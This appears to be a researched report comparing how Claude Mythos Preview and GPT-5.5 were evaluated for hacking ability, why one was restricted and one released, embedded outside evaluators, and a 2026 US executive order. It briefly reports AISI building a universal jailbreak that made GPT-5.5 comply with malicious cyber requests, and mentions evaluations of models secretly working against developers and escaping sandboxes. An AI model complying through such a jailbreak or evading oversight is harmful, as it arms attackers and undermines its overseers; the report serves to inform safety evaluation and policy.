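| Expert-level tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% (73% in an earlier report) | Not reported |
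| The Last Ones, completed | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed | None | None | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. They never reached the industrial equipment, so their failures don't show that they were bad at attacking it.

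GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview were also about level in the average number of steps they completed on The Last Ones. That version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model when AISI first reported. The Decoder describes a chart on which GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22.

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It measures each isolated task by the time a human expert would need, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. The revision matters for anyone who plans to review a threshold a year after setting it, because models would by then handle tasks nearly six times as long, rather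 than nearly three times.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above even the faster trend, but AISI can't say how far above. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It says it is unclear whether the two models represent a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

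### What ten runs can and cannot show

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate on The Last Ones, which is the share of runs that would succeed if AISI ran the test thousands of times. These are the 95% intervals for the results above, calculated with the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method and rounded.

| Result | True success rates that fit the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
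| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap from 26% to 65%. Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it's better to compare the results directly. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and their nine total successes fell by chance among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as six and three would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%.

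AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. It allows up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run, so testing each version could take up to 4.2 billion tokens.

The newer version of Mythos Preview is probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. But the jump from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. The evidence that GPT-5.5 equalled the first version of Mythos Preview is weak for the same reason. Results of 2 and 3 out of 10 are consistent with two equally good models, but also with one model succeeding twice as often as the other.

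How much the exact success rate matters depends on whether an attacker can try again after failing. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. If the first failure alerts a security team, the attacker may not get a second attempt. AISI's ranges had no security team, so they did not test for this.

More realistic tests are also likely to be noisier. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, says that moving from one model to a larger system, and then to several AI agents at once, adds new sources of variation to the result.

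### Why Epoch AI saw a bigger gap

Epoch AI combined its benchmarks into one cyber index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Epoch AI called Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at developing exploits, a much larger gap than AISI's near-tie between the two models suggests.

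Much of the disagreement comes from testing different versions of a model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and some of the first public comparisons used it. People who said the two models were equal may have been right about the version they had results for, but Anthropic's partners were using the stronger one.

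Epoch AI's other explanation is saturation, which happens when models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer tell them apart. Several early comparisons used saturated benchmarks. The gap became visible on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where models could still score higher.

The index includes AISI's tasks and The Last Ones, so it isn't a fully independent check on AISI. The two models' intervals also overlap between 3 and 5 months. Because the index mostly measures exploit writing, Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Organisations that used it reported many more serious flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, tried Mythos Preview, it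 found one real flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms.

Cost can also change the ranking. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. XBOW published the ratio of flaws found to flaws missed, which was about 11 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5. The models therefore found about 92% and 88% of the flaws, a smaller gap than the ratios suggest. XBOW also concluded that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, so the cheaper model could be more dangerous in the hands of a criminal gang with a fixed budget.

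Based on these findings, the version of Mythos Preview that partners used was probably better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but the evidence doesn't show that it was in a different class of danger. Whether that justified treating the two models differently also depends on their safeguards and on who would use them.

### How testers can move a score

A developer may keep training a model after sending testers a version, as happened with Mythos Preview. AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model, even without a new release. Testers should therefore report the exact version they tested, and a developer that later improves the model should have it retested.

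The token budget matters at least as much. To compare models over time, AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. On the ranges, AISI found that models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A failed test shows only that the model failed within its token budget, and a state-backed group may have a bigger one.

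Elicitation means using tools, prompts and computing budget to get a model's best performance in a test. In its automated tests of Nova Premier, Amazon scored a single response to each item. AISI lets a model run a command, see the result and try again, though it says its simple setup still understates what models can do. A low score in Amazon's tests is therefore less reassuring than one in AISI's.

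Testers also count success differently. AISI reports how often a model succeeds in a single attempt, while OpenAI's internal range tests record whether it succeeds at least once in 16. A model with a 30% chance on each attempt would pass OpenAI's test 99.7% of the time, and even one with a 5% chance would pass more often than not. OpenAI's method is sensible if attackers can keep trying, but a reader who compared the two numbers without noticing the difference would badly misjudge the models.

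Testers also choose whether to leave a model's safeguards on. They have to stop the model from refusing if they want to know what it can do, but leave the safeguards on and try to get past them if they want to know what the public could do with it. The Decoder reported that AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards this way and, in six hours, developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to comply with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

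ExploitGym turns off the standard defences in the software under attack, while ExploitBench leaves them on. A model that does well only with those defences off is still useful to an attacker, but it would need to improve before it threatened a fully protected system.

### From a score to expected harm

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to link test scores to harm. The network is a diagram in which each point represents an uncertain factor, such as a model's ability or the strength of a company's defences, and arrows show which factors affect which. Each factor has a set of probabilities. When a new test result arrives, the assessor enters it and recalculates the probabilities of the other factors.

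Here is a small example with invented numbers. An assessor wants to know whether a model can break into a company network that people are actively defending. Before any tests, she thinks there is a 20% chance. The model then completes a range that has no defenders. She reckons that a model with the ability would complete it 90% of the time, but that a model without it would still do so 40% of the time, because the range is easier than the real thing. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

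(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.36

The pass raised her estimate from 20% to 36%. If the range had included defenders, and a model without the ability would pass only 5% of the time, a pass would have raised her estimate to 82%.

She then gives criminals a 10% chance of getting useful access to the model this year if the safeguards are strong, and a 60% chance if they are weak. She also assumes that criminals with access to a model this capable would add 25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, and that such an attack would cost $10 billion. The expected extra harm is 0.36 × 0.10 × 0.25 × $10 billion, or $90 million a year, with strong safeguards, and $540 million a year with weak ones.

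A colleague who started at 5% instead of 20% would reach only about 11% after the same test result, and his estimates of harm would be less than a third of hers. Both calculations are correct, but the two can now see that they disagree about the starting point and can look for a test that would settle it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that probabilities would improve on current all-or-nothing thresholds. They also suggest checking the network that produces these probabilities against known cases, such as a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations. If the network had assigned almost no probability to such an event, it would need changing.

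The method can't make up for missing evidence, though. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that experts disagree about how severe the threats are. Some figures come from security companies, which may overstate a threat because they sell protection against it. Networks go out of date unless somebody maintains them. Even with a good estimate of harm, people have to decide how much harm to accept, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question rather than a statistical one.

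A developer that wanted to release a model could also easily manipulate the result, since choosing a slightly lower probability at each step would make the total much lower. The advantage over a "holistic judgement" is that outsiders could see and challenge each choice if the developer published the network.

### Who runs the tests, and on whose terms

The developer of an unreleased model sets the terms on which outsiders can test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. They point out that the European Union's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

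AISI has published detailed results on both models, including some that embarrassed a developer, such as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. But it depends on companies for access before release. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI describes its agreements with AISI and with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as voluntary. An AISI finding that a model completed a range doesn't oblige the developer to do anything.

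Developers also invite private evaluators to test models before release. XBOW received access to Mythos Preview and published both praise and criticism. Several developers' own documents report scores on CyScenarioBench, a range-style benchmark from Irregular, the laboratory that tested Astra. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that those scores are comparable between companies, unlike those from most in-house tests. OpenAI also asks outsiders to review its testing methods and has subject experts try its models on tasks from their own work.

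NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided. An evaluator that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Some evaluators also have other business with the company, which gives them more to lose.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. Both companies had started by early December, on quite different terms.

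Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with its AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic funds the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. This other business conflicts with an open letter in which a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

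Anthropic's stronger arrangement is with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those redactions.

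METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not about hacking. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help rival developers.

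OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose METR, along with Apollo Research and Transluce, which both evaluate AI models for safety, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside the models.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments, beginning with AI's effect on research speed | Anthropic can redact |
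| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access, and needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, for now |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
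| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

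Critics nevertheless think OpenAI has fallen short of its promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and must approve the researchers and documents that Transluce uses. The blogger thezvi calls the work valuable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says the access is nothing like an employee's. He quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who regard the terms as a retreat from what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement also from September, and says this is only a first phase.

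The critics have the stronger argument about the September pledge. A six-week review of selected tests may be worth doing, but employees don't normally need to agree on a scope before looking at their company's safety records.

None of the six assessments in the table focuses on hacking ability, though Faculty's work for Anthropic includes adversarial testing and could touch on it. Thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An outsider would learn little from this programme about whether OpenAI had been right to call Astra Critical, or had halted development when its framework required it.

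The published terms cover access, confidentiality and publication, but they don't give any evaluator the power to delay a release. An evaluator that found a model too dangerous to sell could say so publicly, subject to any redactions, and the developer would then decide whether to sell it.

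## Why was Claude Mythos Preview held back and GPT-5.5 released?

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their opposite decisions 16 days apart in April 2026. Both companies published their reasons, so outsiders can check whether they disagreed about how dangerous the models were, how well safeguards work, or who should use them. Commercial motives are harder to check because companies have little reason to disclose them.

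### April to June 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. Before that internal launch, the company held a 24-hour review for the first time because it was worried about what the model might do to Anthropic's own systems, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

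Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. After free usage worth up to $100 million, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

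Anthropic monitored these users but did not block them. Its classifiers sorted requests into three groups: prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms; high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as writing exploits; and common uses with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. For a model on general sale, Anthropic planned to block all prohibited uses and most high-risk ones.

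OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals, in February. On 14 April, it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), members verified their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed. Members who provided further verification could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and able to examine compiled software without the source code. A few hundred users were to get it first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*.

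On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding tool. It initially kept the model out of its API, which other companies use to build products on its models, because API use needed different safeguards, but added it the next day. AISI then reported that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

On 30 April, Sam Altman announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, in a post that Neowin reproduced. On 7 May, OpenAI opened a limited preview for organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

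Anthropic released two further models on 9 June, and both were shut down later that month. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

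### What Anthropic said

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

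The company's researchers were more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could also turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete one, and they called this one of the primary motives for the restricted release.

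Anthropic also said it lacked safeguards good enough to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new ones first on a less capable Claude Opus model. Paath's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model with automatic blocks on prohibited and high-risk hacking. In a 22 May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "no company—including Anthropic" had safeguards strong enough for models of this kind.

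Anthropic also held Mythos Preview back to give the maintainers of important software a head start, because it expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to have similar models soon. When it announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's technical post. The company expected defenders to benefit more in the long run but thought attackers might have the advantage during the transition.

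In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its safety framework. Its formal risk assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misbehaving models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The best-known decision any developer has made to restrict a model over hacking therefore did not depend on a cyber threshold. Anthropic also had no published rule for when it could lift the restriction.

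### What OpenAI said

OpenAI had a cybersecurity threshold to apply to GPT‑5.5. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), it rated the model High but not Critical and called its hacking ability "a step up" from GPT-5.4's.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had the safeguards a High model needs before release. The model had stricter classifiers than earlier models, tighter controls on sensitive hacking requests, and new protections against repeated attempts to misuse it. OpenAI had worked on the safeguards with outside experts for months and also relied on account checks and monitoring. It warned that some users might find the new classifiers annoying at first.

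OpenAI had largely committed itself to this view nine days before the release. On 14 April, it wrote that its current kind of safeguards reduced cyber risk enough for broad release of the models it already sold, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more powerful models. It said that only models it had deliberately made more permissive would need tighter limits. This was a forecast, and OpenAI still tested GPT-5.5, but it shows that the company did not expect the model to need Anthropic's approach.

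OpenAI also argued that wide access was good for security, because hacking skills would spread anyway and as many legitimate defenders as possible should have them. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred to extend access based on identity checks and evidence about how each person used the model. OpenAI also thought it could improve its safeguards by watching how people used a released model.

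### Did they measure different things?

Perhaps the two companies would have agreed if they had run the same tests. Epoch AI found that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, which gives this explanation some support.

The companies also compared their models with different predecessors. Their CyberGym scores show why that matters.

| Model | CyberGym score | Who reported it |
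|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67%, later revised to 74% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | OpenAI |

Anthropic's CyberGym score rose from 67% to 83% between one model and the next, which the company called a "striking leap", while OpenAI's rose from 79.0% to 81.8% with a model it called "incremental but important". OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.5 gave attackers little extra help, since GPT-5.4 was already on sale. That argument is weaker than the table suggests, because Epoch AI thinks the best models have almost reached the maximum on CyberGym, and AISI's hardest tasks showed a much bigger gap between OpenAI's two models. The companies may also have run CyberGym differently.

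CyberGym also doesn't test the ability that worried Anthropic most, which was writing exploits that run an attacker's code. Anthropic tested this by giving its models crashes that an earlier model had found in an old version of Firefox and asking them to write such exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded with four different flaws, while Claude Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what malicious code can reach, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

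OpenAI instead asked whether a model had reached Critical. When it later rated GPT-5.6 High, it explained that two models in that family could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview had come closer to doing that, at least in Linux, so an assessor using OpenAI's wording might have rated it Critical. But an outside group found that an early version couldn't discover a new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox, which would count against that rating.

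A real difference in exploit-writing probably explains part of the caution about Mythos Preview, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic sold a model of the same class two months later. The main change by June was in the safeguards around the model. Mythos 5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at hacking tasks, according to Epoch AI, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only.

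### Did they trust safeguards differently?

The companies' statements support this explanation best. OpenAI said in April that its safeguards were good enough for broad release, and Anthropic said in May that no company's safeguards were good enough for a model like Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 belonged in the same class as Mythos Preview, one of the companies was wrong about whether GPT-5.5's safeguards were good enough.

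AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which The Decoder described as bypassing every safeguard. This gave some support to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, because a skilled attacker who found a similar method could have used a public GPT-5.5 account much as a vetted defender uses a permissive model. But the testers had an easier job than a criminal who has to avoid being caught, since they did not risk losing their accounts.

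Anthropic's later conduct also fits its explanation. It said in April that it would try out safeguards on an Opus model, did so, and then sold Fable 5 with safeguards. But only 18 days before that release, it had said that no company had adequate safeguards. In the same update, Anthropic said it hoped to release such models "in the near future", so the release didn't contradict the claim, but the timing suggests that the work was nearly finished. People outside the company had little chance to see what had improved in those 18 days.

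Anthropic also had an interest in telling customers that its competitors' safeguards were inadequate, and its May update includes no test results for those safeguards. OpenAI had an equally obvious interest in calling its own "industry-leading". Neither *Project Glasswing* nor *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the safeguard failure rate above which the company would refuse to release a model, and an auditor would need that number to decide between the two companies.

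### Did they value defenders' access differently?

OpenAI's objection to choosing defenders centrally suggests that the two companies disagreed about benefits as well as risks. Anthropic started with organisations whose software many others use. When such an organisation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals and small firms outside Project Glasswing. OpenAI cared more about reaching those smaller defenders directly. A company with a custom website can't rely on Microsoft or the Linux Foundation to check that site for flaws.

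Anthropic replied in effect that most defenders didn't need Mythos Preview yet. In a technical post excerpted in *Claude Mythos preview* (skybrian, 2026), it said that models already on sale were extremely good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. If so, keeping Mythos Preview from the public denied attackers a lot and defenders less. This is a strong argument for a short restriction, though exploits are useful to defenders too. Epoch AI explains that a model that can write an exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from checking false alarms.

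Wider access would also have helped defenders only to a limited extent. By May, some open-source maintainers were asking Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Thousands more people searching the same projects would not have produced more patches, although wider access could have helped companies that check and repair their own code.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less than OpenAI's language suggests. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid deciding "arbitrarily" who got access, but it still chose who could use its most permissive models. It restricted access further when it couldn't see what users were doing, for example when they reached the model through another company's platform. The scheme was meant to rest on clear criteria, but Willison found its announcement "difficult to follow". Anthropic said from the beginning that it eventually wanted many people to be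 able to use models like Mythos Preview safely.

The companies disagreed about who should get access first, which helps explain why Anthropic began with about 50 organisations while OpenAI planned for thousands of people. It doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld a version with safeguards from everyone else. Anthropic's doubts about safeguards are a better explanation for that.

### Was it about money or publicity?

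Some people suspected that Anthropic had reasons other than safety. Epoch AI reported that unnamed sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, arguing that GPT-5.5 had similar test scores and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. The harshest version of this accusation is that the restriction was marketing, because calling a product too dangerous to sell gets it a lot of attention. Another suggestion is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve the public. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* mentioned the company's computing limits alongside the stated safety reasons.

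The price makes the computing explanation somewhat plausible. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as GPT-5.5 for input and just over four times as much for output, which may mean that it was expensive to run. But Anthropic could have used a high price to limit demand without restricting access. It also offered to give away $100 million worth of computing, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at list prices, so if computing was scarce, Anthropic was still willing to commit a large amount of it to security work. A shortage could have made the restriction easier to accept without being the reason for it.

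Critics who say Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for marketing may mean that it made up the danger or that it enjoyed the attention. The evidence is against the claim that it made up the danger. AISI independently found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, and Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities weren't "just 'hype'", although it was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release proves little, because only seven weeks had passed when Epoch AI wrote and the public version had safeguards. If anything, it is evidence that those safeguards work.

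Nobody can rule out the second version. The launch brought Anthropic much attention and the public support of some of the world's largest technology companies. *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview*, by the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76, reports that drafts leaked eleven days before the announcement already warned that the model could start a wave of attacks that defenders couldn't keep up with. This shows that Anthropic didn't add the warning after the leak to impress the public. It doesn't show why Anthropic wrote the warning, and the company could have believed it while also knowing it would attract attention.

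OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release GPT-5.5. Sales brought in money, and the announcement covered coding and office work at much greater length than security. Willison interpreted GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI announced a week after Mythos Preview, as OpenAI's response to that model. But the Trusted Access programme existed before Mythos Preview, so OpenAI didn't create it in response.

Commercial motives probably made both decisions easier, but they are a poor explanation of the difference unless Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. Anthropic also wanted revenue, and it gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model. Outsiders would need the companies' internal records from March and April to know more.

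### How different were the decisions?

The releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look more alike when the comparison includes their safeguards, which the usual comparison leaves out. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners without safeguards that blocked their requests, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with such safeguards in place.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Safeguards | Users |
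|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Monitoring, but no automatic blocking | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer refusals, with identity checks | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers |
| By 23 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Automatic blocks on high-risk hacking | General public |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Stricter classifiers and monitoring | Paying users, then API customers |
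| 23 April | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for defensive work | Verified defenders |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger checks on users | Some defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Classifiers that block hacking | General public |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Some safeguards lifted | Organisations with Mythos Preview access |

Mythos Preview is best compared with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both models refused relatively little and were available only to vetted users. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It mainly refused fewer requests, and OpenAI restricted it for that reason rather than for extra ability.

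OpenAI's examples show how much the refusals mattered. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a published flaw in common web software and offered safer help. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit and tested it on a sample program, but refused when the user then asked it to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built that attack and ran it successfully against a test service. Even with Trusted Access, the safeguards were supposed to stop users from stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

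The comparable public models are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Both companies sold a capable model with safeguards and kept a more permissive one for vetted users, but OpenAI did so first. For 47 days, from 23 April to 9 June, the public could buy OpenAI's guarded model but no equivalent from Anthropic. Their disagreement was over whether safeguards were ready during those weeks.

The two companies also differed over how much access to give verified individuals outside a few trusted organisations. OpenAI was willing to let many of them use GPT-5.5 to write exploits for defensive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxed some safeguards for security professionals, but in May Anthropic described it as covering the models already on general sale. Only Glasswing participants had access to Mythos Preview. Broader access helps more defenders, but it also gives criminals more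 accounts to steal or obtain by lying. OpenAI recognised this risk and, from 1 June, required individuals using its most permissive models to have stronger account security.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's system. On 6 October it expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1, and said that existing Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access level. Both companies still offer guarded models to the public and more permissive ones to approved users. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic has continued to release the two together, with Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

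## Can the United States government stop a release?

No federal law gives the United States government general power to approve or forbid the release of an AI model. But in June 2026 the government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Later that month OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public at the government's request. Both events happened while officials were still designing the voluntary review system that President Trump had ordered on 2 June.

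### Executive Order 14409

One early plan would have let officials see new models before the public did, but not necessarily block a launch, according to eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch*. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

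The order he eventually signed is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review that works like this:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a secret testing process that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
2. They choose a threshold, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the government's electronic spying, makes this determination after consulting other officials.
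3. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, even while the model is still in development.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

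The order's text places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release. News reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Alder could give government testers access at the start of September. If they found on 20 September that the model could break into power stations, they could warn Alder and help it choose its partners, but the order gives them no way to change either date.

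The order also doesn't list any safeguards that a covered model must have. OpenAI's High level requires OpenAI to have protections in place before release, but a model that crosses the government's threshold only becomes eligible for a review, which its developer can decline.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later clause preserves any powers departments already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt forced into a review couldn't sue based on section 3(c) alone.

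The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that intelligence agencies don't usually lead evaluations of commercial products. Developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards. The firm also warns that companies can come to feel they have to join a voluntary scheme.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy explains that an executive order can't create new mandatory rules or penalties unless it enforces powers Congress has already granted. She therefore thinks the government can't make companies hand over their models for testing without invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

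### The export-control order

Export controls, which Congress had authorized before Trump signed the order, let the government restrict which foreign countries and people may receive American technology. According to LawAI, a research institute, the administration used them on 12 June, ten days after the signing, to prohibit Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, dates the prohibition a day later and says it also covered Mythos 5.

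Under the order, Anthropic could still sell both models to Americans. But it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models worldwide. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days, which means it ended around 1 July.

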